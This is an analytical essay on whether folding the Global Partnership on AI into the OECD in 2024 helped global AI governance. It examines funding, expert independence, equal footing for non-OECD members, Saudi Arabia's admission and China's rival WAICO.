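# Was merging the Global Partnership on AI into the OECD good for global AI governance?

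## What GPAI was and why its members merged it with the OECD

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) began in 2020 as a forum where governments and outside experts worked together on AI. In July 2024, its members merged it with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The case that this helped global AI governance rests on steadier funding, a permanent staff and a shorter path from expert work to government policy. The case against the merger is that GPAI may have given up its independence, and that countries outside the OECD may have less influence in a body run from within it.

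The OECD is a Paris-based organisation of 38 mostly high-income countries that compares its members' policies and agrees common standards. In 2019 it adopted a Recommendation on AI, which it updated in 2024. The OECD (2024) describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Under its principles, usually called the OECD AI Principles, AI should respect human rights and democratic values and be transparent, secure and accountable. The principles are not legally binding. Countries outside the OECD can also formally accept them, a step known as adherence.

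### From a climate-style panel to a partnership

GPAI started as a Canadian and French idea. On 7 June 2018, shortly before a G7 summit under Canada's presidency, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron called for an international study group on AI. The two governments hoped it would become a global point of reference for research results and good practice, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). That December, they announced a mandate for an "International Panel on AI" at a G7 conference, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community* (2019). The panel was modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research, WIRED reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*. Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel was to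 write reports and assessments at its members' request "in order to guide AI policy development".

The United States stayed out for more than a year. According to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China’s influence* (2020), White House officials feared that the group would hurt American technology firms, although it could neither regulate companies nor issue binding recommendations. France's digital minister, Cédric O, replied that an American refusal to join would help China. By May 2020 the White House had accepted much the same argument. Its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged that the Trump administration was generally sceptical of multilateral agreements but called this one an important check on China's approach to AI, according to South China Morning Post's *US will join G7 artificial intelligence pact*.

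American entry shaped what the body became. Andrew Wyckoff, a former OECD director, wrote in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) that Washington supported placing GPAI at the OECD and suggested the OECD AI Principles as its foundation. He also put the change of name down to US membership, because the administration wanted no association with the climate panel. The order of events is a little different: WIRED was already using the new name in January 2020, when the United States was still the only G7 member outside. The new name may have been a concession to bring the Americans in. (Wyckoff also dates the Canadian and French G7 presidencies a year too early, so his chronology needs some care.)

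GPAI launched on 15 June 2020. The UK Government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists 15 founding members: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. By March 2024 it had 29 members (28 countries and the EU). Argentina, Brazil and Senegal were among those that joined later. Wyckoff, who is otherwise critical of GPAI, calls this growth its clearest success.

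### A secretariat in one place, the experts' work in others

Before the merger, GPAI had two parts with different funders. The OECD hosted a secretariat in Paris, which served the governments' side of the partnership. The experts, about 150 by 2024, sat in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two "centres of expertise" supported these groups. CEIMIA, a non-profit in Montreal, supported the first two, and a centre at Inria, the French computer science institute, supported the others. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025), which covers the year to March 2024, describes this division of labour and notes that in December 2023 the members appointed a third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology in Tokyo, to support work on generative AI.

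The OECD supplied offices and staff for the meetings of governments, while the centres, which their own countries funded, helped carry out the projects. The OECD was formally only an observer in GPAI. It also had its own AI programme, with a working party of governments and an expert network called ONE AI. Much of the later argument about duplication comes from this overlap.

### What went wrong, according to a man who had hosted it

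The fullest public account of GPAI's troubles is Andrew Wyckoff's essay for Brookings, an American think tank, published in September 2024, two months after the merger. According to his profile pages at Brookings and the OECD, both titled *Andrew Wyckoff*, for more than a decade he directed the OECD directorate that hosted GPAI and oversaw the work on the AI Principles, and he retired in July 2023. He is therefore well placed to know but also an interested party. He concludes that the merger will fix GPAI's problems, so his account of those problems deserves checking against other evidence.

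He begins with control, writing that Canada and France liked the legal convenience of the OECD but wanted an independent institution that they would lead. In his account, because their two centres organised all the substantive work, other members saw little of GPAI as their own, and institutes elsewhere had no clear way to contribute. Papers from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre, partly support this. One of the five strategic objectives it adopted in 2021 was to showcase the AI ecosystems of Quebec and Canada, and 56% of the projects it supported involved experts or organisations from there. That aim is natural for a centre with Canadian funding, but awkward for one that supports half of an international partnership's working groups. However, CEIMIA also reports collaborations with 23 governments, and the members had begun to spread the work before the merger by choosing Tokyo for a third centre.

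GPAI also had trouble with funding. To attract members, its founders implied that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind. The secretariat's need for a proper budget became clear only slowly, and according to Wyckoff, the uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover and lost momentum. He estimates that a new international body needs at least US$5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Before the merger, the contribution to the GPAI secretariat stood at EUR 54,000 per member. If all 29 members paid that every year, the annual total was under EUR 1.6 million, though the centres also had their own funds.

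Wyckoff overstates part of the funding argument when he writes that it is nearly impossible for foreign governments to give money to centres like those in Montreal and Paris. CEIMIA raised more than C$7.7 million from outside sources in its first years, including C$3.3 million from the United Kingdom for work on data justice and data trusts and C$1.5 million from Singapore for a project on privacy-enhancing technologies. Its non-profit status probably helped. Foreign governments could therefore pay for particular projects they liked, but this money did not keep a secretariat in Paris staffed from year to year, and CEIMIA's figures do not contradict Wyckoff on that point.

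Wyckoff thinks the most basic problem may have been GPAI's mission. Experts joined believing they would make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that policy belonged to officials with formal mandates, meeting at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should supply practical tools for carrying it out. The founding texts support his account fairly well. Under the 2018 mandate, the panel was to guide policy development. In the 2020 launch statement, the founding members wrote instead of bridging "the gap between theory and practice", and credited the OECD, the host chosen by the UK Government and its partners, with international AI policy leadership. The experts do not seem to have kept to this narrower role. In GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, one working group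 recommended that members consider a formal framework for regulating AI, which is policy advice in the ordinary sense.

Wyckoff concludes that this confusion left GPAI with a "dearth of useful outputs", while the OECD's own experts produced things governments needed, including a definition of AI and a scheme for classifying AI systems. The people who did GPAI's work disagree. The same annual report credits GPAI's experts with "useful, practical tools". CEIMIA counts 50 deliverables from 28 projects by March 2024 and classes 34 of them as applied. A year later, in its *Rapport d'activités* (2025), it reported that more than 60 organisations had tested or adopted its projects' results since 2021. These figures are self-reported and mix GPAI's projects with CEIMIA's own, but they make it hard to maintain that nothing usable came out. The adoption count includes trials, so it doesn't show whether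 ministries took much notice.

### How the members decided

None of this forced a decision until the hosting arrangement ran out. The secretariat was hosted under a memorandum of understanding between Canada, France and the OECD, which was to end in December 2023. The other members were not parties to it, which fits Wyckoff's complaint about control. The best record of what followed is the concept note that GPAI (2024) issued on 26 June 2024. The secretariat wrote it at the members' request, so OECD-based staff drafted the account of a choice that concerned their own future. The members' Executive Council, a governing body below the ministers, approved the text.

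During 2023 the members tried to negotiate a new memorandum and failed. The published record does not include a reason. They then backed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to agree on a lasting model. At the New Delhi summit in December 2023, they welcomed the chair's proposal to refer the question to a small working group. Ministers at the summit also pledged to strengthen GPAI's "independent identity".

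Eighteen members initially joined that group, which met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it presented two options to the Executive Council. GPAI could keep its governance structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could create a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Council chose the joint body the same day and asked the group to work out the details. The members set some priorities for the redraft: GPAI should keep its identity and brand, countries should have inclusive participation and representation, operations should serve the members, and it should be easy to engage with experts, including the centres, and to produce different kinds of output. The wish for operations that "serve the Members" is consistent with the complaint that the founders' centres had too much control, although nobody put it that bluntly in an official paper. Officially,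 the members wanted to reduce costs and duplication, and to stop running two overlapping secretariats.

Members were still settling the details in the last week. On 4 June the Executive Council approved a draft on condition that it clarify the role of the centres. After a revised version was posted on 7 June, one unnamed member asked for more changes on budget oversight and on the "equal footing" of all members, whether or not they belong to the OECD. The resulting text rules out any distinction between members in any aspect of the partnership's operation. Countries outside the OECD had the most to gain from that sentence, and its late addition suggests that at least one government did not think the earlier wording protected them enough.

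On 26 June the Executive Council made its final clarifications and sent the note to the ministers for approval by written procedure. The note would count as approved if no minister commented by 28 June. Two days is very short for a decision to merge one international body into another, and silence is a weak form of consent. But officials had discussed the plan at three Council meetings since March, and the hosting arrangement had four days left. It seems more likely that the Council was rushing to meet that deadline than trying to avoid scrutiny by the ministers.

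GPAI ministers made the change public at a meeting in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. India, which held the chair, reported that members had reached consensus after "extensive discussions and deliberations" (Press Information Bureau, *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council*, 2024). In the New Delhi Declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers announced "a renewed vision for GPAI through an integrated partnership with the OECD", joining all OECD and GPAI countries, 44 in total. They used the word "merger" only for the two expert networks, not for the partnership as a whole. But Slovenia, a founding member, wrote that GPAI "has merged" with the OECD (Government of Slovenia, *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI*, 2024). CEIMIA dates the formal change to 1 July, the day after the hosting arrangement expired, and calls it a turning point.

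### What to compare the merger with

An independent GPAI with a secure budget, a clear mission and broad ownership had never existed, and it was not one of the two options before the Executive Council. Comparing the result of the merger with such a GPAI is still useful because it shows what members gave up hoping for.

The rejected option was more modest. It would have kept the existing governance structure, and presumably the strong position of the Montreal and Paris centres, but moved the secretariat out of the OECD, which supplied its legal and administrative base. Members would have had less than four months from 7 March to find the secretariat a new home and staff, and the concept note mentions no candidate. They would also have had to fund it, when money was already a weak point. In return, the secretariat would no longer have been bound by the OECD's rules. A defender of independence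 has to show that this was worth the risk, and that GPAI would have worked better under the old plan outside the OECD than it had inside.

Without the merger, GPAI might also have collapsed. If members had reached no agreement by 30 June and had not managed a second extension, the secretariat would have lost its host. Much of the applied work could have continued, because the centres had national funding and CEIMIA was already building its own project portfolio. Members would more likely have lost the forum where India, Brazil, Senegal and others outside the OECD sat with the G7 governments as full members. How much credit the merger deserves for preserving that forum depends on how much say those countries have in the new one.

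## Who decides, pays and publishes: what became of GPAI's independence

Half a year before the merger, ministers promised in GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity". The same paragraph lists the OECD, along with the G7, the G20 and UNESCO, among the outside forums GPAI should work with. In July 2024 the ministers recalled their promise in the New Delhi Declaration and, three paragraphs later, announced the partnership with the OECD. They did not explain there how the partnership fit with the promise.

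Whether GPAI kept its independence depends on which kind the ministers had in mind. GPAI could be independent of the OECD, with its own staff, money and rules. Its experts could be independent of governments and free to publish what they found. Its members could be independent of Canada and France, the founders whose centres ran much of the work. The merger clearly made GPAI less independent of the OECD and its members more independent of the founders. The result for experts is more mixed. Wyckoff, the former OECD director, supports the merger, and the best evidence against it comes from GPAI's own rules and records.

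### Equal members under OECD rules

The Plenary, in which every member has a seat, now makes most decisions. It meets at least twice a year, and under GPAI's concept note it adopts the work programme and budget, admits new members and approves reports. Ministers meet as the Council, normally once a year, to set a general direction and endorse what the Plenary has done. A smaller Steering Group meets about once a month to prepare proposals but cannot make decisions. The Secretariat, staffed by the OECD, drafts documents, organises meetings and carries out the work programme.

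The Plenary decides by consensus, so any member government, inside or outside the OECD, can hold up a decision. This gives a country like Senegal more influence than a majority vote would, because OECD countries outnumber the others by 38 to eight. When members approved the merger, arrangements were also under way to let nationals of every member country apply for jobs in the Secretariat, which matters because the Secretariat writes the drafts. Countries outside the OECD have also shared the chair. India did so with Slovakia in late 2024, Serbia with Slovakia in 2025, and Singapore with South Korea at the Council meeting in February 2026, according to the co-chairs' statement from GPAI (2026). However, the rules do not reserve a place for them.

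At the first Council meeting after the merger, in Belgrade in December 2024, someone suggested that the ministers' declaration should mention UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. According to the summary record from GPAI (2025), the Serbian chair answered that members were not fully aligned and kept to the text they had already negotiated. Five months earlier, in New Delhi, GPAI's ministers had reaffirmed their commitment to the Recommendation. The record does not identify the objectors, so it is unclear whether the newly added OECD countries objected or an older member had changed its mind. Either way, deciding by consensus stops large members from outvoting small ones, but it also lets any government keep something out of a declaration.

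### Who adopts the budget

Members may agree on their own working methods, but the partnership operates under the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations. This makes it hardest to put members on an equal footing over money. The Plenary approves the partnership's budget by consensus, including the fee for countries outside the OECD. But this budget is also part of the OECD's overall budget, which the OECD Council adopts (a different body from GPAI's Council of ministers). The OECD's member countries decide the size of the overall budget and the programme of work every two years. According to the OECD's financial statements, the Secretary-General can spend within the budget once the OECD Council has approved it.

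India, Brazil and the other non-OECD members have no vote at that stage. They can refuse a budget in the Plenary, but they cannot restore money that the OECD Council cuts. They also have no direct authority over the staff. Under the *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development*, the Secretary-General appoints them and is responsible to the OECD Council. Equal footing therefore gives all members the same say over how the partnership spends its money, but not over the final amount it receives.

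This may seldom matter in practice, because every OECD country also sits in the Plenary, and a government that has agreed to a budget there has little reason to overturn it later. GPAI is more likely to lose money through general budget cuts or a dispute unrelated to AI. The United States provides nearly 21% of the OECD's budget, so a dispute between Washington and the OECD could leave GPAI short of money even if no GPAI member wanted that.

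The countries without a vote on the OECD budget also pay very little towards it. The merger cut their annual fee from EUR 54,000 to EUR 20,000. There were eight of these countries by mid-2026, according to the member list in the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, so together they owe EUR 160,000 a year. The concept note leaves open whether the European Union, which takes part in OECD work under a separate protocol, owes the fee too. OECD countries pay no separate fee because they already fund the organisation's core budget, which was EUR 229.9 million in 2024, according to the OECD's *Member countries' budget contributions*. The eight fees would equal about 0.07% of that budget.

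Wyckoff estimates for Brookings that a new international body needs US$5–7 million a year. The eight fees would cover 2–4% of that, so OECD countries fund nearly all the core work. The comparison is rough, because a new body would need to pay for offices, lawyers and administrators that the OECD already has. The concept note also gives no figure for what the OECD spends on AI. The merger gave members a permanent source of money but did not guarantee an amount.

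For the smaller members this is still a good bargain. The old fees fell far short of Wyckoff's estimate, and an independent secretariat would have had to raise the rest every year. A country that pays EUR 20,000 now gets a veto in the Plenary and the services of an established organisation, but it depends on the OECD countries' willingness to keep paying.

Although members are equal, richer ones can still have other advantages. The regular budget does not cover Council meetings, and GPAI expects the country in the chair to pay for them, whether it hosts them at home or in Paris. That could discourage a poorer member from seeking the chair, although the rules allow other arrangements. Governments can also make voluntary contributions to particular projects, so richer members can speed up work they care about, an option Senegal probably lacks.

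### Two reports on scraped data

Two reports on web scraping show what changed for experts. AI companies use web scraping, the automated copying of online material, to collect training data. Yann Dietrich, a GPAI expert, contributed to both reports. One went through the official programme, and the other came from a project that experts ran themselves.

In the official programme, the Secretariat writes an outline with experts' help and takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments. It then writes the full report, again consulting experts. The Plenary must approve the text and "declassify" it, the OECD's term for releasing a document for publication, before the report can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos. According to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, GPAI approved and released its scraping report on 30 January 2025. The report drew on a GPAI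 project that Dietrich co-chaired with Lee Tiedrich and that had published its own reports in 2022 and 2023. Because that project began before the merger, the report can't be used to judge every step of the new process.

Experts who want to start their own project must inform members through the Secretariat. Members then have three weeks to comment on the proposal and on its use of a separate "affiliated" brand. The project gets no money from the partnership. The rules don't give members a veto, but they do not specify what happens if a government objects strongly. The brand became "GPAI Associated Project", and the centres are supporting nine such projects in 2026, according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*.

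Dietrich's other report, *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025), came out under this brand. It used 25 interviews and two workshops to study how data owners and AI developers could share data on fairer terms. Inria, which hosts the Paris centre, produced the report, and volunteer advisers steered it. Two OECD divisions reviewed the draft. GPAI's members did not approve it, and Inria published it with a notice that it should not be taken as their position.

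The two reports differ in tone. The OECD's summary of the official report describes scraping as a widespread practice that also serves research, and identifies the companies involved only by type. The proposed remedies are voluntary: a code of conduct, standard contract terms, technical tools and better public information. The Inria report, by Constantin and colleagues, calls the scraping behind modern AI models "untrustworthy" and names Meta as having downloaded protected books from the "shadow" library Library Genesis. Government approval probably explains some of this difference, since a text that needs the agreement of more than 40 governments is unlikely to accuse a particular company. It does not explain all of it, because the Inria report deals mainly with EU law and so had fewer legal systems to reconcile. The official report also kept ideas that GPAI's experts had worked on before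 the merger, including standard contract terms.

GPAI's experts used to publish reports under the GPAI name with a disclaimer instead of government approval. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023), for example, carried a notice that it gave the experts' personal opinions and that GPAI was "a separate entity from the OECD". One project with the Oxford Internet Institute applied AI principles to working conditions at Amazon in the United Kingdom and at Sama, a data annotation firm in Kenya and Uganda. The results are archived in the OECD's *GPAI expert reports from the Working Group on the Future of Work*. Experts could still do such a study, but they would have to find the money and accept the lesser label of "associated project".

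This freedom ended gradually. Experts could still publish reports planned before the merger without members' approval, and GPAI's *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (2025) came out this way almost a year after the merger. The OECD has also publicised unapproved work, posting the Inria report on its website in February 2026 (OECD's *Inria Centre of the GPAI Expert Community*) and promoting it in an article, OECD's *Rethinking AI data*.

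Experts lost more control over the choice of work. The old Steering Committee, made up of six non-government members and five governments, developed work plans and set up working groups, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. In the new Steering Group, experts can propose projects and agenda items, but governments decide in the Plenary.

In exchange, the centres and the co-chairs of the expert groups sit in the Plenary as observers, beside representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. They can join the discussion before governments decide, but they can't block a decision. Wyckoff sees this as a clear gain, because GPAI's work now has a direct route into OECD policy recommendations. He is probably right about experts who joined GPAI to influence policy, because arguing with officials over a draft may achieve more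 than writing a report those officials never read. Experts who wanted to criticise governments or companies are worse off. Observers also have to attend to be heard, and the list of delegation heads at the Belgrade Council names business, trade union and technical bodies but no civil society group.

### The name on the report

GPAI kept its name, as its members had wanted, but readers can easily miss it. In February 2026 the OECD published a paper on AI agents in its series OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers. The Plenary had discussed the paper the previous November, and delegations from 16 countries gave comments, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, credits the paper to the OECD and describes all 16 countries as OECD members, although three of them (Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Singapore) are not. The filing codes have also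 changed, from GPAI(2023)2 for the 2023 ministerial declaration to DSTI/DPC/GPAI(2025)/18/FINAL for the paper on agents, which places GPAI beneath an OECD directorate and one of its committees.

Before the merger, GPAI's members could still move its secretariat out of the OECD. To leave now, they would have to build and fund a new secretariat, while the OECD kept its staff and its AI programme. A defender of the merger can reply that GPAI never had much separate existence to lose, since the OECD had hosted its secretariat from the start. That is largely true of its administration.

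### What Canada and France gave up

The other members have gained influence that the founders lost. The expert groups that the Montreal and Paris centres once organised are now part of a single expert community, which all members oversee and the Secretariat coordinates. Any member can nominate experts to it. Each centre has one seat on the Steering Group and observer status in the Plenary, and needs the Plenary's approval to publish under the plain GPAI name. For the rest of 2024, the transitional rules gave Steering Group seats to 16 governments (counting the EU), including Canada but not France.

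Canada, France and Japan are still the only members that host centres. The concept note envisages no new ones for now, although every member may designate a national AI institute to take part in the expert community. The three centres seem to want an identity of their own. CEIMIA's *Network of Centres for International Cooperation in AI* presents them under a joint name that does not include GPAI.

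Their funding is a more serious limit on independence. Associated projects give the experts the most freedom, but the partnership does not fund them, so they rely heavily on three national governments. In May 2026 the centres held their annual workshop in Brazil, at the invitation of its science ministry, with 75 people from more than fifteen countries. The workshop helps to choose future associated projects, so other governments can influence them. But CEIMIA's *Innovation Workshop Associated with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) also notes that the topics matched Canadian priorities. CEIMIA's director, Sophie Fallaha, added that the centre intends to align its future work with Canada's forthcoming national AI strategy. Although experts in Montreal can publish without the Plenary's approval, they probably could not keep doing so for long without the Canadian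 government's support.

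## Who belongs and who can join: countries outside the OECD

Equal footing helps only member countries, and most countries outside the OECD are not members. Before the merger, six of GPAI's 28 member countries were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. The merger added 16 countries, all OECD members, so those six became a smaller share of the membership. Malta and Saudi Arabia have since joined, and GPAI's co-chairs welcomed them at the Council meeting in New Delhi in February 2026. The OECD's list from mid-2026 includes no later additions.

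| | Member countries (without the EU) | Outside the OECD | Share outside the OECD | Latin American | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 28 | 6 | 21% | 3 | 1 |
| July 2024 | 44 | 6 | 14% | 6 | 1 |
| Mid-2026 | 46 | 8 | 17% | 6 | 1 |

Critics can read these figures as a sign that GPAI has become more of a rich countries' club. Wyckoff, writing for Brookings, counters that the merger brought six more countries into the OECD's AI work, where they now have the same say as its members. This defence is probably right for those six, since they can still block a decision and the partnership now decides on a larger programme. But each will find it harder to get its own proposals adopted. Senegal, for example, once had to persuade 27 other countries and the EU, and now it has to persuade 45.

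OECD members are also not all rich or European. The 16 additions included Chile, Colombia and Costa Rica, which doubled GPAI's Latin American membership. The other 13 were all European, and Senegal is still the only African member.

### The promise to poorer countries

In the New Delhi Declaration of July 2024, GPAI's ministers reaffirmed their commitment to a diverse membership, "with a particular focus on low and middle-income countries". The OECD (2024) also announced that the new partnership aimed to welcome developing and emerging economies committed to its Recommendation on AI. According to GPAI's summary record, several delegations raised the subject again at the Belgrade Council that December.

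So far the members have not kept this promise. Malta and Saudi Arabia are both high-income countries, while four middle-income countries from outside the OECD (Argentina, Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) joined in the four years before the merger. The numbers are small, and the members spent part of the last two years reorganising, so the slowdown may be temporary. But in their February 2026 statement, the co-chairs don't mention poorer countries when discussing membership. They describe expansion "on the basis of shared values" as an important objective and ask for a diversity of national and regional perspectives, which Malta and Saudi Arabia can also provide.

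### How a country gets in

A government that wants to join writes to the Secretariat. If a first check goes well, the government may receive an application form. The completed form goes to the members unchanged. The applicant may attend some meetings while it waits. All members must agree to admit the applicant, which then exchanges letters with the OECD to make its membership formal.

The OECD's published conditions require an applicant to:

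- adhere to the OECD Recommendation on AI
- show a "proactive role in advancing responsible AI, grounded in human rights", at home and internationally
- show that it can nominate experts who know enough about AI to inform the partnership's work
- pay the annual fee of EUR 20,000.

New members face a slightly stricter adherence requirement than earlier members did. GPAI's old terms of reference contained a word-for-word copy of the OECD AI Principles, and under GPAI's concept note, countries that had accepted only this copy could stay. Newcomers have to accept the OECD's own Recommendation. The legal difference is minor because the principles are the same and still not binding. The political difference may matter more, because a government wary of the OECD now has to endorse one of its instruments before it can take part.

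The fee is unlikely to keep many countries out. The other conditions are harder to meet for the countries the ministers said they wanted. A government with few AI specialists and no AI strategy has the most to learn from GPAI, but it would struggle to show that it plays a proactive role or to find suitable experts. Saudi Arabia, which has spent heavily on AI, would find both much easier.

Applicants also need the consensus of existing members, so any member can keep a country out for political reasons. China, for example, would need the agreement of the United States, which joined GPAI partly to counter Chinese influence.

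### What Saudi Arabia's entry does to the human rights condition

In the Belgrade Declaration from GPAI (2024), ministers reaffirmed individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights as their shared values. Fourteen months later, the co-chairs welcomed Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, as a sign of GPAI's "momentum". They did not explain how it met the human rights condition.

The members may have read the condition narrowly. It concerns a country's work on responsible AI, so an applicant could try to meet it with ethics guidelines and international projects, whatever its wider record on rights. The members may also have wanted Saudi Arabia for its money and growing AI industry, or hoped to influence its policies from within. No member objected strongly enough to block its entry.

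This makes the condition a much weaker test. The next applicant with a poor human rights record can point to Saudi Arabia, and a member that wants to refuse will need a better argument. Countries are also supposed to keep meeting the conditions after they join, but the OECD's published conditions include no procedure for checking whether they do.

A looser membership test has some merit, because a body that admits only like-minded countries can't do much to bring others closer to its principles. GPAI is more open to non-democratic governments than its founding language suggests. But the first country to benefit was wealthy, so its entry did little for the pledge on poorer countries.

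### Help without a vote

Governments can also work with GPAI without joining. The Plenary can accept them as observers, and the Council can invite them to ministerial talks on particular subjects. GPAI is developing an AI Policy Toolkit with countries and organisations outside its membership. A government can use it to map its existing AI policies, choose priorities and find examples from other countries.

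The OECD's *From dialogue to delivery* (November 2026), by Lucia Russo and three co-authors, gives an example from Southeast Asia, where workshops on the Toolkit were held in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026. Officials from the region also attended roundtables in Tokyo, one of which covered AI alongside shipbuilding and steel. Japan and the United Kingdom supported the programme. Besides a list of gaps in their policies, the participants in Bangkok wanted to know which steps to take first, how to coordinate ministries and how to adapt the Toolkit to their own circumstances.

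Russo and her co-authors conclude that the main challenge now is to make principles work in practice rather than to define them. That conclusion suits the OECD, whose members wrote the principles, but a government that had no part in writing them might still want to discuss them. Even so, help with applying the principles may be more useful to a small ministry than a seat in the Plenary. However, the countries receiving this help can comment on the Toolkit but cannot vote on GPAI's work programme or budget. Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country with a vote.

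### China's alternative

Seven other Southeast Asian countries have signed up to a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November, when China had just become the first country to ratify the agreement, its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

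Any state can join WAICO, which has no test of shared values. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. WAICO's priorities are to train people and build AI capacity in developing countries, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. This description comes from *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China. SESEC calls WAICO a counterpart to GPAI for developing countries.

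Brazil, Senegal and Serbia, half of GPAI's original non-OECD members, are among the 29 founders of WAICO. The evidence is better for some than for others. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) names only five signatories besides China, none of which belongs to GPAI. Tanjug's *Serbia becomes WAICO founding member* (2026) reports that Serbia's government announced its decision to join. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) confirms Brazil, and a photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) places a Brazilian minister, Esther Dweck, at the ceremony.

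SESEC's membership list includes Senegal among ten African founders. Reuters also counted ten in a report carried by AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), so SESEC is probably right to include Senegal.

WAICO has attracted many of the countries that GPAI's ministers said they wanted. SESEC lists 13 African members, while GPAI has one. But signing an agreement is easy, and WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC described it. SESEC notes that most of the members have limited technology of their own, and leaves open whether they will have a real say or simply adopt Chinese standards. Senegal may have equal rights on paper in both bodies but still depend on their richer members.

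### How far apart are the two bodies?

The most systematic comparison so far is by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. The authors, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared 15 international AI agreements, strategies and organisations. They recorded who could join each one and how much of an organisation it had, such as a charter, a secretariat and a budget. They also scored how strongly its founding texts stressed different principles, giving each principle 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of the scores into an index:

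orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

A negative score means a body leans towards rights and safety, and a positive one means it leans towards sovereignty and development. GPAI scored −1 and WAICO +2. Guey and colleagues conclude that no established global body combines membership open to every state, no values test and an agenda centred on development. Apart from WAICO, only China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a declaration without an organisation, combines all three. They also found that none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies and agreements centres its agenda on development. If that is right, WAICO is promising poorer countries something that GPAI and its allies mostly do not.

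The gap that WAICO fills is less clear-cut than the paper suggests, because UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI is also open to all and scores +1. The paper describes the Recommendation as near the centre, but places GPAI, which scores −1, firmly in the rights-and-safety group. The scores were also not tested to see whether other people would give the same ones, and WAICO was scored from proposals, before anyone had signed the agreement.

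The study is even less help in judging the merger, because it bases its score for GPAI on the 2020 founding statement and classes GPAI as a body that selects members by their values. That fairly described the founders' intentions, but it fits less well now that Saudi Arabia is a member.

Guey and colleagues also predicted that few countries would belong to both bodies. The prediction has held, as three of the 37 members on SESEC's list (8%) belong to both. But it was a fairly safe prediction, since 38 of GPAI's 46 countries are in the OECD and none of those signed. Of GPAI's eight members from outside the OECD, three belong to both bodies.

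### Did the merger push countries towards WAICO?

The merger changed GPAI in the same way for all six original non-OECD members, but only three are on SESEC's list; Argentina, India and Singapore are not. Each country's relations with Beijing and Washington probably explain this split better than GPAI's rules do. Serbia is an especially poor example of a country the merger drove away, because it co-chaired GPAI in 2025. WAICO is open to any state, so the three on the list did not have to choose between it and GPAI.

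The reasons governments gave have little to do with GPAI either. Serbia's government cited scientific cooperation, shared experience and joint research projects. ANTARA reported that Indonesia, which does not belong to GPAI, cited economic development and the UN's development goals. In *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO*, Cameroon's telecoms regulator, ART, celebrated the country's place among the "pioneering nations" of AI governance. GPAI cannot easily offer that status to a country joining now, because others have already settled the body's principles and procedures.

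Official statements are weak evidence, because governments seldom announce a grievance when they join something. Seven months after the merger, Brazil was plainly unhappy with the wider system. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, its foreign minister, Mauro Vieira, called for an inclusive process with adequate representation of developing countries and a role for the UN, according to O Mundo Diplomático. He was not speaking about GPAI.

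The three countries would probably have joined WAICO anyway. The other 34 countries on SESEC's list were outside GPAI before the merger and stayed outside afterwards. GPAI's language about democratic values may have put some of them off, but the founders chose that language in 2020, before the merger. The merger can more fairly be criticized for not making GPAI any more attractive to them.

### Is GPAI diverse enough?

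In a September 2024 Brookings essay, Wyckoff argued that the merged body's membership was diverse enough to avoid the charge of exclusivity, yet small enough to act quickly. It has not avoided that charge. Guey and colleagues argue that a values test keeps much of the world out of bodies like GPAI, and SESEC's comparison with WAICO implies a similar complaint.

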